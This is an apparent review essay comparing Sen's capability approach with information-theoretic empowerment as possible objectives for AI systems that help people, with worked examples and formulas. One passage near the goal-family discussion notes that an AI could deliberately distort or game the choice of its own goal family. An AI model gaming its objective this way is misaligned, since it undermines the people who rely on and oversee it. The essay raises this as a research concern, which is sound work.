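# Human Capabilities and Information-Theoretic Empowerment: Should an AI Weight People's Options by Their Worth?

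## What capabilities and empowerment measure

The capability approach is a framework in economics and philosophy for judging how well people fare by what they are really able to do and be. Information-theoretic empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent (a person, an animal or a machine) can influence the future it will perceive. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced capabilities in 1979 to correct the way economists measured welfare, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and others developed the idea. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, defined empowerment in 2005 while looking for a general drive that could guide an organism or a robot with no particular task.

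Capabilities and empowerment both bear on how to design an AI system that helps people. Such a system needs an objective, and one candidate is people's freedom, which the system would increase by leaving them able to do more and letting them decide what to do with that ability. A program can compute empowerment from a model of the world, but the measure counts every distinguishable future the same. A capability assessment normally starts with the question of which futures matter, and there is no formula for answering it. The designer must therefore choose between counting a person's options equally and weighting them by their worth.

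### Functionings, capability sets and conversion factors

Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, objected to two common ways of comparing how people fare, by their resources and by their utility, such as pleasure or happiness. In Sen's counterexample to the first, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), two people have identical resources, but one uses a wheelchair. She can go only where a wheelchair can go, and she has already spent part of her money on the chair. Utility can also mislead, because she may be easy to please and the able-bodied person very hard to please, in which case a policy of equal happiness would send more help to the able-bodied person, who needs it less. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, adds the example of a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion or propaganda has taught to be satisfied with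 his lot. Although he really is content, that is poor evidence that he is living well.

Sen instead looks at people's lives directly. A *functioning* is something a person is or does, such as being well nourished, travelling or taking part in public life. A *capability* is a functioning, or a combination of functionings, that the person is really able to achieve. Her *capability set* contains all the combinations open to her, and she lives one of them. Combinations matter because a woman may be able to hold a full-time job or look after her father at home, but not both.

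The word "really" excludes freedoms that exist only on paper. A citizen may have the legal right to vote but lack the capability because the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport. Another may live next door to a polling station but lack the capability because her society bars women from voting or she would risk violence if she went.

Sen uses the contrast between fasting and starving to show why he separates functionings from capabilities. A person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little and be in the same physical state, but the first could eat and has chosen not to, while the second has nothing to eat. Their capability sets therefore differ greatly, though a survey of what people consume would not distinguish between them.

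Sen usually illustrates how resources turn into capabilities with a bicycle. The bicycle is a resource, and getting about is a functioning. Whether the bicycle lets its owner get about depends on *conversion factors*: personal ones (whether she can ride and is fit enough), social ones (whether custom lets a woman cycle alone) and environmental ones (whether there are roads and bridges). Custom can also raise the amount of goods that a functioning requires. In *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, Sen (1983) uses an example from Adam Smith, who observed that in eighteenth-century England even the poorest respectable person would have been ashamed to appear in public without leather shoes. Appearing in public without shame is the same functioning everywhere, though the goods it requires differ between countries. Sen can therefore hold that poverty has an "absolutist core" while granting that the necessities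 of life change.

Sen developed the approach through the 1980s and 1990s, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* calls his book *Development as Freedom* (1999) the most comprehensive statement of it. He never fixed a list of the capabilities that count, but Nussbaum names ten central ones and asks governments to secure a threshold level of each for every citizen, which makes her version a possible source of weights.

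### Empowerment as a channel capacity

Empowerment began with an observation by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, that a bacterium does better with more sugar around it, a chimpanzee with higher rank and a person with more money in the bank. They proposed that each of these advantages gives its owner more options, and they wanted one quantity that would cover all three cases without a separate scoring rule for each. A later survey, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, opens with an everyday version of the idea, asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes, even if they had no bottle to open.

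Counting the actions available to an agent is a poor measure of its control over its world, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives the extreme case of an agent that has a hundred actions but no control over its world, because all of them lead to the same perceived result. Empowerment uses information theory, Claude Shannon's mathematics of communication, to account for both problems.

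*Entropy*, written $H$, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, and a draw among eight equally likely outcomes has $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits.

Next comes *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

Here $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. The mutual information equals $H(Y)$ if $X$ determines $Y$, since no uncertainty remains, and is zero if $Y$ is independent of $X$.

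The third step treats $X$ as the input to a channel, such as a telephone line, and $Y$ as the output. How much information gets through depends partly on how often the sender uses each input. *Channel capacity* is the amount that gets through when the sender uses the inputs in the best possible proportions, which is the maximum of $I(X;Y)$ over all probability distributions $p(x)$ on the inputs.

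Finally, Klyubin and his co-authors took the world itself as the channel. The inputs are the agent's actions $A$, and the output is the later state $S'$ as the agent perceives it. *Empowerment* in the present state $s$ is the capacity of that channel:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s).$$

$A$ may be a single action or a sequence of $n$ actions, with $S'$ the state after the last one. Whoever applies the formula has to choose the time horizon, $n$.

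The empowerment formula takes a maximum over every way the agent could distribute its choices, so the result does not depend on the agent's actual habits or plans. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes empowerment as a property of the state, the way the environment behaves and the available actions, but not of the agent's policy (its rule for choosing among those actions).

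When every action has one certain outcome, the formula collapses into a count. Knowing the action then removes all uncertainty about the outcome, so $H(S' \mid A) = 0$ and the mutual information is simply $H(S')$. Entropy over a fixed set of outcomes is greatest when all of them are equally likely, and the agent can always make them so by spreading its choices evenly over the outcomes, using only one of any group of actions that lead to the same place. With $N$ distinguishable reachable outcomes,

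$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \log_2 N.$$

Uncertainty lowers empowerment. If a lift has two buttons for two floors and always goes to the chosen floor, whoever presses the buttons has 1 bit of empowerment. If it goes to the wrong floor one time in ten, empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits, and if it goes to the wrong floor half the time, empowerment is zero because the buttons no longer make any difference. For noisy channels like this, researchers usually find the maximum with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts from a guess at $p(a)$ and improves it step by step.

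In their second 2005 paper, Klyubin and colleagues tried the formula on a simulated agent on an endless square grid. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, so after $n$ moves it can be in any of $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells. Five moves give 61 cells, or 5.93 bits, wherever it starts. The researchers then placed a box on the grid. If the agent cannot move the box, the score dips to as little as 5.86 bits nearby. If the agent can push it, the score rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because each final arrangement of agent and box counts as a separate outcome. But if the agent's sensor does not register the pushable box, the score is 5.93 bits everywhere. In a ten-by-ten maze, the same team found that cells with high ten-move empowerment were, roughly, those with a short average distance to all the others. These are toy worlds, but they show that the same formula can track physical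 reach without containing any description of boxes or walls.

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) vary the 2005 definition by letting each action depend on what has happened so far and scoring the whole path instead of the end state. In a world without chance, their version equals $\log_2$ of the number of distinguishable trajectories, so two routes to the same place count as two trajectories.

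### One bicycle, two people

Suppose two neighbours own identical bicycles. Anna can ride, and by the end of an afternoon she can be at any of eight places: home, the corner shop, the clinic, the school, the market, the library, the station or her sister's house. Ben cannot ride and walks with difficulty, so he can be only at home or the corner shop. Assume that each of them reliably reaches the place they choose.

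Anna and Ben have one bicycle each, so an inventory of resources shows no inequality. Anna's empowerment is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits and Ben's is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. Each additional bit stands for a doubling, so Anna can reach four times as many places. A capability assessment also puts Anna ahead, but based on what each person can do. She can see a doctor, borrow a book or visit her sister, and Ben, on his own, can do none of these.

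Riding lessons, if Ben's health allows them, would take him from 1 bit to 3 without changing what he owns. If a flood closed the bridge and cut off four of Anna's places, she would drop to 2 bits and lose whatever those places made possible. A second bicycle for each of them would double their resources but change neither their capabilities nor their empowerment. Both measures reflect conversion factors that an inventory leaves out, because both depend on what people could do in their current situation.

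Both measures are also independent of what people actually choose. Anna can spend every afternoon at home without losing any capability or any bits of empowerment. For the same reason, both measures distinguish fasting from starving. Someone who fasts with a full cupboard can end the day fed or unfed, which gives him 1 bit of empowerment, while someone with no food will end it unfed whatever he does, which gives him zero.

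The two measures do not fully agree on social conversion factors, though. On Sen's account, the woman who may face violence if she votes lacks the real freedom to vote. The empowerment formula counts voting and being beaten as one outcome and staying at home as another, so it gives her the same 1 bit as a woman who can vote safely. The threat lowers her score only so far as her injuries, or the fear of them, would reduce what she can do within the time horizon. The formula fully captures the effect of a closed bridge, because the closure removes outcomes, but it has no term for a punishment that makes an outcome worse without removing it.

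### Where value comes in

The missing price is one example of the main difference between the two ideas. Klyubin and colleagues consider the chief advantage of information theory to be that the measure does not depend on the task or on the "meaning" of actions and states. This lets one formula apply to both a bacterium and a robot. They also point out some odd results. If evolution selected for empowerment and maintaining senses took resources, animals that live in total darkness would tend to lose their eyes. An animal that could produce a flash and see it would keep both abilities, whether or not the flash was useful to it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe goals as "completely absent" from the measure.

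In the bicycle example, Anna's score therefore depends only on how many places she can reach. If a second corner shop replaced her clinic, she would still have 3 bits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a choice between two equally good brands of washing liquid, which hardly matters for most purposes. That choice scores 1 bit, the same as the choice between eating and going hungry.

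Sen separates two questions that any assessment has to answer, which are what the objects of value are and how valuable each one is. Answering only the first allows some comparisons. If one life has more of some valued thing than another and no less of any, it is better, whatever the relative importance of the things. Sen calls this a dominance ordering, and it ranks Anna above Ben, since she can reach everything he can and more. But if Anna lost access to the clinic, it could not rank her against a neighbour who can reach the clinic and the school but neither the market nor the station. For that, someone must judge how much a clinic matters compared with a market. Empowerment can rank any two people without this judgment, because it counts each outcome once. Economists have also found an axiomatic argument for this rule.

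Capability theorists disagree about whether capabilities are valuable by definition. Sen writes of the doings and beings that people have reason to value, and many who follow him build that into the concept. Others, including the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, want a neutral concept, under which the ability to pollute and the ability to kill are also capabilities. They argue, for example, that a researcher who studies domestic violence needs to ask whether husbands are able to beat their wives with impunity, and a definition that admits only good capabilities would rule the question out. The neutral concept seems better for description, but it does little to make capabilities more like empowerment. Its defenders still expect whoever applies the framework to select the capabilities relevant to the purpose, and when the purpose is to judge how well people fare, that selection depends on value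 judgments. Computing empowerment also involves choices, such as the time horizon and which states to tell apart, but it can be done without asking whether an outcome is good for anybody.

### Robots that look after human empowerment

In the early work each agent raises its own empowerment. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed that robots should also look after people's empowerment. They started from Isaac Asimov's rules for his fictional robots. A robot must not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm; it must obey orders; and it must protect itself, with each rule giving way to the ones before it. Words such as "harm" are hard to define even for lawyers, and a robot perceives the world very differently from a person, so Salge and Polani replaced the words with three channel capacities. The capacity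 from the robot's actions to its own sensors stands in for self-preservation, and the capacity from the human's actions to the human's senses stands in for protecting the human. The third capacity runs from the human's actions to the robot's sensors, and a robot that keeps it high stays within the human's influence and responds to the human predictably.

Only the second of these makes human freedom an objective. The robot estimates how much empowerment the person would have in each situation it could bring about, and heads for the one where the person would have the most. In one simulation, a laser beam bars a person's way, and the robot can block the beam without damage. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then reach the floor beyond, and low when the robot stands right beside the person and gets in the way. When the robot is far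 away, its position makes no difference. The robot had no rules about lasers or keeping its distance. In a related experiment with a computer game, a companion character that combined several such measures escaped an attack and then killed the enemies who threatened the player.

Salge and Polani offer their principle as a heuristic, not a complete account of ethical behaviour in robots, and their own demonstrations are simulations of very simple situations. The robot needs a workable model of what the person can do and perceive, and a suitable time horizon. Laws often restrict what people may do now to prevent damage later, as environmental rules do, and a robot that looks only a few steps ahead would account for the restriction but not the benefit. They conclude that the principle is best suited to short-term matters, such as keeping out of someone's way.

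The empowerment score does not account for what options are worth. This hardly matters in the laser room, where there is only one barrier and more floor is rarely a bad thing, but it matters when the robot has to choose which options to open. Suppose Ben can reach his home and one shop, and the robot can clear one of two blocked paths for him. The first path leads to the clinic and would let him reach three places, or 1.58 bits. The second leads to two more shops that sell the same goods as the one he can already reach, and would let him reach four places, or 2 bits. A robot that maximises Ben's empowerment clears the path to the shops. A designer who thinks this is the wrong path can change the list of outcomes so that the three identical shops no longer count as three, or give the clinic a greater weight than a shop. Weighting the clinic requires the designer to say how much greater its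 weight should be and on whose authority it is set.

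## Deciding what counts as an option

Measuring freedom requires a list of outcomes to count or weigh. Merging Ben's three identical shops into one entry changes that list and the path the robot clears, even though the designer has assigned no weights. For empowerment, the list depends on which differences between states the world model represents, which of those the person perceives, and how far ahead the calculation extends. Capability theorists choose their list by asking which functionings people have reason to value.

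### States, sensors and horizon

*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026), a working draft, proves that the $\log_2 N$ rule for actions with certain outcomes holds for any grouping of the world's states into outcomes, so the number of bits depends on the grouping. If the model records only whether Anna is at home or out, she has 1 bit instead of 3. If it records both which place she is at and whether she is wearing a hat, she can reach sixteen outcomes and has 4 bits, as many as she would have if she could cycle to eight more places.

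Csaky also shows that a finer description can add at most the maximum uncertainty that remains about the finer outcome once the coarser one is known. The hat can add at most 1 bit, because someone who knows where Anna is has only "hat" or "no hat" left to guess. But ten light switches that she can set before she leaves the house would add 10 bits if the model included them. In one of Csaky's constructions, an agent that maximises its own empowerment spends its effort on a variable like this, which it can set freely but has no use for, and never discovers the hidden fact it needed. His remedy is to count a variable only if changing it would improve the agent's evidence about a chosen target or change its reward for a task, which means that somebody has to choose the target or task first.

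The next choice concerns what people can perceive. A change that the sensors don't detect adds nothing to the score, as with the pushable box that the simulated agent could not sense. Researchers can use this deliberately to decide what counts before the calculation starts. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that if the calculation includes only location sensors, empowerment measures only influence over future location. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the same choice with a matrix that selects the parts of the future state that the agent wants to control.

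Empowerment also depends on what the person knows at the outset. Suppose a lift has two unmarked buttons, and each is equally likely to be the one for the upper floor. Someone who knows the wiring has 1 bit of empowerment. Someone who doesn't has none, because either button gives an even chance of either floor. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) calls the version that averages over the unknown conditions "context-free" empowerment, and it is never higher than the version that treats them as known. A robot meant to raise Ben's empowerment must use one of the two. Labelling the buttons adds 1 bit if the robot counts only what Ben knows, but nothing if it credits him with its own knowledge of the wiring.

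Positions, temperatures and bank balances vary continuously, so the modeller must also choose how precisely to measure them. Without noise, an agent could distinguish infinitely many outcomes and its capacity could be infinite. *Multi-Agent Empowerment* therefore adds noise to the simulated sensor. For one quantity with normally distributed noise, the capacity is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + P/N)$, where $P$ is the power of the signal and $N$ the power of the noise. Halving the size of the noise divides $N$ by four, which adds about 1 bit when the signal is much stronger than the noise. The score therefore depends on the assumed precision, and someone who can move freely in three dimensions gains about 3 bits if the modeller assumes a sensor twice as precise.

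A designer may count the places where a person can end up or, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do, the whole paths she can take. On the empty grid from the 2005 experiments, counting paths nearly doubles the five-move score, from 5.93 bits to 11.61, because $5^5 = 3125$ different paths lead to the 61 cells. The choice of time horizon can also reverse the order of two people, even when neither horizon is wrong. For example, a woman on a small island might be able to reach sixteen places within half an hour and the same sixteen by nightfall, which gives her 4 bits either way. Another woman, who lives beside a remote railway halt, might be able to reach only her home or the platform within half an hour, which is 1 bit, but any of 64 towns by nightfall, which is 6 bits.

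### How a list of goals acts as a set of weights

Many of these distinctions matter to nobody, so a designer might list things that people could want instead of listing states of the world. Heitzig and Potham (2026) do this in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They want AI systems to increase human power, which they calculate from each person's ability to attain many possible goals. A *goal* is a set of states in which some wish comes true, and the *goal family* is the list of possible goals. The AI does not try to find out which goal a person has. If she is certain to attain whichever of $k$ goals she picks, her individual power is $\log_2 k$ bits. A more general formula covers goals that she might fail to reach.

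With better transport, Ben can be sure of attaining any one of five goals: eating a hot meal, seeing a doctor, visiting his sister, borrowing a book and attending a council meeting. His score is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. If we replace "eating a hot meal" with ten goals, one for each dish already on the café's menu, the list has fourteen entries and his score is $\log_2 14 = 3.81$ bits. Ben can do nothing new, but his score has risen by more than the 1 bit he would gain if the original list doubled in length.

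Heitzig and Potham require *neutrality*, meaning that the score must treat all goals alike, so a longer list of dishes gives food more influence. Hot meals make up a fifth of the first list and ten fourteenths, or 71 per cent, of the second. A designer who kept the original five goals but counted the meal ten times would also get $10 + 4 = 14$. Splitting a goal therefore has the same effect as giving it a larger weight, and a designer can reproduce any set of whole-number weights, without mentioning weights, by splitting each goal into the right number of parts.

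The split could change what a robot does. Suppose that Ben must lose either nine of the ten dishes or the other four goals, which are the doctor, his sister, the library and the council. With the fourteen-goal list, losing the nine dishes leaves him five goals, or 2.32 bits, while losing the other four leaves him ten, or 3.32 bits. A robot that maximises his score would therefore keep the dishes. With the five-goal list, losing the other four would leave him one goal and 0 bits, so the robot would give up the nine dishes instead.

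Heitzig and Potham restrict the goal family only by an axiom they call coverage, under which every state of the world must belong to at least one goal. A family whose only goal is "be in some state or other" satisfies the axiom and gives everybody 0 bits at all times. A family with a separate goal for every grain of sand on a beach also satisfies it. They hope to derive the goals from the general knowledge of human wishes in large language models, which would avoid collecting data about particular people. This could introduce other distortions, because people write far more about restaurants than about dialysis, and a list drawn from their writing may well divide restaurants into finer categories. An AI could also distort the goals deliberately, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report that they are studying, in a companion manuscript, how an AI with this kind of objective could game the choice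 of its own goal family.

Appendix E.2 of Heitzig and Potham's paper is an attempt to remove this discretion. The two authors acknowledge there that some goals come in many more variations than others, that some are much broader, and that a separately specified family therefore invites both error and manipulation. Their remedy is to make every possible state of the world model a goal, so that nobody draws up a list. The construction is simplest when the possible futures form a tree, in which each state has exactly one history leading to it. If a person is certain to reach any state she aims for, and the robot does not discount delayed goals, then the number of goals $N(s)$ open to her in state $s$ follows the rule

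$$N(s) = 1 + \sum_{s'} N(s'),$$

where the sum runs over the states that can come next. The 1 stands for the present state, which she has already attained, and her score is $\log_2 N(s)$. The full version multiplies each term by factors for delay and for the chance of failure. It also saves computing time, since the program no longer has to add up results over a separate set of goals.

Under the remedy, nobody can lengthen the list without changing the world model, which also has to predict what will happen. But the remedy does not settle how finely the model should divide the world. If Ben's five goals are five end states, the rule gives $1 + 5 = 6$ goals, or 2.58 bits. If the model records ten dishes instead of a single hot meal, the rule gives $1 + 14 = 15$, or 3.91 bits. He would also get 3.91 bits if the model kept the single hot meal but recorded his journey to the doctor as ten successive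 states, because each stage would count as a goal. In worlds that are not trees, where a person can return to the same place, the appendix treats each possible continuation from the present as a goal, so two routes to the doctor count as two goals.

We cannot choose between these models by accuracy, because "Ben ate lunch" and "Ben ate lentil soup" may both be true. Heitzig and Potham include the level of granularity among the things that independent testers should try to break, and warn that "convenient" world models and goal sets could lead to wishful thinking. But a fine division is sometimes justified. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that goals such as "never enter the room", or eating an apple after finishing the coffee, concern a path instead of a single state, and a model can represent them as states only if each state records the history that led to it. So a designer who leaves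 histories out to keep the count down also leaves out some things that people want.

### Starting from functionings

In his lecture *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) treats the choice of list as a question about the "space" in which to judge freedom. Economists already use one list of options, the budget set, which contains every bundle of goods a consumer can afford. Sen grants that one could value this set for its own sake, as a measure of freedom, but because it lists only goods, it leaves out conversion factors. His own list consists of functionings, such as avoiding escapable illness.

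Besides the distant polling station, the lecture gives a graver example of a freedom that exists only on paper. Sen observes that many major modern famines happened when food was fairly plentiful, because particular groups, such as landless labourers, lost the legal means of getting it. A list of permitted actions would not have shown this loss of options.

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari 2023; journal version 2024) turns this idea into a formal model for judging AI systems. Every agent $i$ in the model is a human being. One of the paper's cases is an older adult whose memory is beginning to fail and who finds it hard to plan meals, buy the ingredients and avoid buying the same thing twice.

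| Symbol | Meaning | For the older adult |
|---|---|---|
| $\vec{x}_i \in \mathcal{X}_i$ | Resources, out of all the combinations she could obtain | Money, a kitchen, perhaps an AI system for sale |
| $\vec{c}_i$ | Her characteristics | Eyesight, memory, skill at cooking |
| $\vec{s}_i$ | Conditions in her society | Shops, buses, customs |
| $f \in F$ | A way of using what she has | Planning a week of meals and cooking them |
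| $\vec{b}_i = f(\vec{x}_i; \vec{s}_i, \vec{c}_i)$ | The functionings that result | Eating well, living alone, having friends to dinner |

Her freedom $Q_i$ is the set of all functionings that she can produce in this way:

$$Q_i = \{\vec{b} \in B_i : \vec{b} = f(\vec{x}; \vec{s}_i, \vec{c}_i) \text{ for some } f \in F,\ \vec{x} \in \mathcal{X}_i\}.$$

The value judgment lies in choosing $B_i$, which contains only functionings relevant to some plausible life plan. This restriction excludes grains of sand, but someone has to decide which life plans are plausible and which functionings are relevant to them.

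London and Heidari then pick out two parts of $Q_i$ that matter more than its size. The first, $Q_i^*$, contains the lives in which she meets a minimum level of every basic capability. A function $r$ rates each life on a list such as Nussbaum's ten, and a threshold $\vec{\theta}_i$ sets the minimum on each item. The other is the set of *maximal life plans*:

$$M(Q_i, v_i) = \{\vec{b} \in Q_i : \text{no } \vec{b}' \in Q_i \text{ has } v_i(\vec{b}') \succ v_i(\vec{b})\}.$$

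Here $v_i$ rates each life on each thing she values after careful thought, and $\succ$ means "at least as good on all of them and better on one". The ratings stay separate because London and Heidari do not want to assume that a person can express everything in her life on one scale.

Suppose the older adult values independence and company, and rates each plan out of 5 on both, in that order. Cooking for herself and having friends to dinner rates (4, 3), moving in with her son (1, 4), and living on delivered meals (3, 1). Cooking beats delivered meals on both values, so her maximal plans are cooking and moving in with her son. When her memory fails and cooking becomes impossible, delivered meals join the maximal plans, because they now offer the most independence. An AI system that plans healthy meals within her budget, keeps track of what is in the cupboard and guides her through the recipes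 restores a life she prefers to delivered meals, without taking anything away. London and Heidari call this *assistance*. If her son removed the cooker while she could still use it, nothing left to her would be as good as cooking on both values, so he would break one of their two necessary conditions for a permissible interaction. The other condition is that the interaction must not empty $Q_i^*$.

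In this model, an AI system that adds only trivial options gives a *weak benefit*. London and Heidari's example is a smart speaker that lets its owner play music without reaching for a phone, which for many people advances no life plan. The ten dishes at Ben's café would probably belong here too, unless food is central to his idea of a good life. But the definitions are incomplete. Under the formula, a person's real freedom improves only if at least one life in the old $Q_i^*$ has a better counterpart in the new one. For someone who starts below a threshold, the old set is empty, so the condition cannot be met, although London and Heidari describe lifting people over a threshold as the most significant benefit.

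Applying the list also takes much more knowledge than computing a channel capacity. An AI would have to know what the woman could obtain, what she is able to do, how her neighbours would treat her, which minimum a person with her disabilities should have, and what she values on reflection rather than what she wants at the moment. Cooking is a creative pleasure for one person and a chore that keeps another independent. An alarm that reports the woman's movements to her son would help her if she cared more about safety than privacy, but otherwise London and Heidari would class it as unjustified paternalism. They offer their criteria as a common vocabulary for designers and ethicists, say they do not intend anyone to automate them, and expect serious ethical and technical difficulties if someone tried. Heitzig and Potham also avoid starting from such a list because it requires this deep understanding.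 They prefer an AI that needs only the structure of the world and a model of how people behave when they pursue a given goal.

Even London and Heidari face the choice of horizon. Their model describes a person at the time of her interaction with the AI and holds her characteristics and society fixed, though both may change over the years. They call the choice of time span "itself ethically significant" and leave it open.

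### Goods that other people bring about

An empowerment list counts each outcome only so far as the person's own actions can make it happen, but much of what makes a life go well is done by other people. Sen uses the example of malaria. Suppose a health authority rids a village of the disease by draining the marshes around it. A villager who would always have chosen to live without malaria now does, though she didn't drain the marshes and has no say over whether the mosquitoes return. Sen argues that her freedom has increased anyway. He distinguishes control, which concerns who makes and carries out the decisions, from *effective freedom*, which a person has when whoever is in control consistently does what she would choose, and does it because she would choose it.

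The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought this stretched the idea of freedom too far. He objected to Sen's account in 1993 and again in *Amartya Sen's Unequal World* (1994), a review of Sen's *Inequality Reexamined*. In his view, freedom is something people exercise, and the villager exercises nothing. She has gained a desirable state, and calling it a freedom adds nothing. Similarly, a baby thrives on its food without exercising any capability. If "capability" covers only what people achieve by their own activity, the approach leaves out much of what is good for them, and Cohen called the resulting picture of human life too "athletic". If the word also covers what others do for them, a capability theorist seems to be measuring how well people fare and calling it freedom.

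Sen's answer rests on what the person would choose. If a second authority gets rid of malaria by moving a whole village to a distant town against the inhabitants' wishes, both groups are free of the disease, and a record of that one functioning shows no difference between them. But only the first group got what it would have chosen. Cohen could reply that the groups differ in whether their wishes came true, and that having a wish granted is still not the same as being free to decide. That seems right about the word "freedom", but it does not show that the difference is unimportant. In the 1987 lecture, Sen was already willing to let critics use another name, provided they gave the thing itself its due importance.

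Other defenders of the capability approach concede less to Cohen. Some argue that a person can be free without acting, as long as her preference would prevail if she expressed one. By that standard, the villagers' freedom depends on whether the authority answers to them, and a landowner who drained the marshes as a favour and could flood them again would have given them much less freedom. Others accept that well-being can be passive but say that capabilities are meant to guide public policy. A government may reasonably aim to put people in control of certain parts of their lives, even if some good things reach them without their control. This seems the better defence of an athletic policy, but it does not show that the villagers' health should count for nothing in assessing what the authority has achieved.

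The issue is more pressing for an AI that can predict people's wishes. If an assistant buys exactly the groceries Ben would have bought, because he would have bought them, he has effective freedom over his shopping, but if he cannot change the order, he has no control over it. London and Heidari accept such substitution only in narrow circumstances. In one of their cases, two friends are talking on a subway platform when one of them, distracted, boards a train going the wrong way, and the other drags her off. They consider this justified because the second friend knows what the first would choose if she were paying attention, the first is ignorant of a relevant fact, there is no time to tell her, and the force is proportionate to the mistake. An assistant with time to ask will rarely meet the third condition.

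Empowerment does not account for effective freedom. Draining the marsh raises empowerment only through the later actions that good health makes possible. Suppose a villager can reach two places with malaria and eight without it. If she was certain to be infected before, draining the marsh raises her empowerment from 1 bit to 3. If the illness were painful but did not restrict what she could do or perceive within the horizon, draining the marsh would not change her empowerment.

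The formula can even favour a worse policy. Suppose the authority gives each villager a perfectly effective bed net instead of draining the marsh, and the model of the world records whether a person is ill. A villager who uses the net stays healthy and can reach eight places, while one who does not falls ill and can reach two. Each villager therefore has ten outcomes to choose from, or 3.32 bits, compared with 3 bits if the marsh is drained and the disease is gone. The extra 0.32 bits come from the option of having malaria. A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore hand out the nets and leave the marsh alone. If the designer had left health out of the state description, both policies would score 3 bits.

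Counting goals instead of outcomes does not help much. If the two possible goals are "well" and "ill", Heitzig and Potham's score is 0 bits whenever either one is certain whatever the person does. They interpret this case as one in which neither the person nor nature has any power. If chance decides between the two with even odds, the score is −1 bit at the setting they recommend. Making everybody well for certain would therefore raise the score by 1 bit, and so would making everybody ill for certain, apart from the effect of illness on the other goals they could reach. London and Heidari's model can distinguish certain health from certain illness, because draining the marsh changes $\vec{s}_i$ in a way that improves bodily health in every life open to the villager, and the definition of $Q_i$ does not depend on who drained it.

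## Deciding whether the number of options is enough

Once a designer has decided which options to list, the simplest score is the number of options. Economists argued about this score fifteen years before the first papers on empowerment appeared. They asked when one *menu*, the set of options a person can choose from, gives more freedom of choice than another. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three plausible axioms and proved that anyone who accepts all three must rank menus by the number of options alone, a principle they called naive.

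### How three axioms lead to counting

Write $A \succeq B$ for "menu $A$ offers at least as much freedom as menu $B$", $A \succ B$ for "strictly more" and $A \sim B$ for "the same amount". The axioms are:

- *Anonymity*: $\{x\} \sim \{y\}$ for any options $x$ and $y$. A person with only one option has the same freedom whatever that option is.
- *Strict monotonicity*: $\{x, y\} \succ \{x\}$ whenever $x$ and $y$ differ. Someone with a single option gains freedom from a second.
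- *Independence*: if $x$ is in neither $A$ nor $B$, then $A \succeq B$ exactly when $A \cup \{x\} \succeq B \cup \{x\}$. Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared one, never changes their order.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives a short proof. He assumes that each menu offers as much freedom as itself and that the relation is transitive (if $A \succeq B$ and $B \succeq C$, then $A \succeq C$). He does not assume in advance that every two menus can be ranked.

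The proof first shows that menus of equal size tie. Anonymity gives $\{a\} \sim \{c\}$, and independence lets us add $b$ to both sides, so $\{a, b\} \sim \{b, c\}$. Anonymity also gives $\{b\} \sim \{d\}$, and adding $c$ yields $\{b, c\} \sim \{c, d\}$. By transitivity, $\{a, b\} \sim \{c, d\}$. The same steps, repeated, cover menus of any size. It remains to show that an extra option always helps. Strict monotonicity gives $\{a, b\} \succ \{a\}$, adding $c$ to both gives $\{a, b, c\} \succ \{a, c\}$, and so on. A menu of five therefore beats any menu of four that it contains, and that menu of four ties with every other menu of four. With $|A|$ for the number of options in $A$, the result is

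$$A \succeq B \quad \text{exactly when} \quad |A| \geq |B|.$$

When outcomes are certain and each option leads to a different one, empowerment ranks menus the same way as counting their options. Menu $A$ gives its owner $\log_2 |A|$ bits, which rises with the number of options. Empowerment also satisfies each of the axioms. Every menu of one option scores 0 bits, a second option raises the score to 1 bit, and adding the same new option to menus of $m$ and $n$ options gives scores of $\log_2(m+1)$ and $\log_2(n+1)$, which keeps the menus in the same order. An objection to counting as a measure of freedom is therefore also an objection to empowerment, at least where outcomes are certain.

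Pattanaik and Xu's theorem does not apply where outcomes are uncertain. Foster cites the economist Walter Bossert, who pointed out in 2000 that the theorem assumes people have complete control, so an undesirable option never comes about by accident. Empowerment does account for accidents, but not for how bad they are. A lift that goes to the wrong floor one time in ten gives its user 0.53 bits of empowerment, whether the wrong floor is safe or on fire.

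### Three excellent options and three dreadful ones

Sen replied in the same special issue with *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice* (1990). His best-known objection compares two sets of three options. In Foster's adaptation, one person can choose between a "great", a "terrific" and a "wonderful" option, and another between a "bad", an "awful" and a "dismal" one. Counting options gives them equal freedom, and empowerment gives each of them 1.58 bits. Sen thought it absurd to call them equally free.

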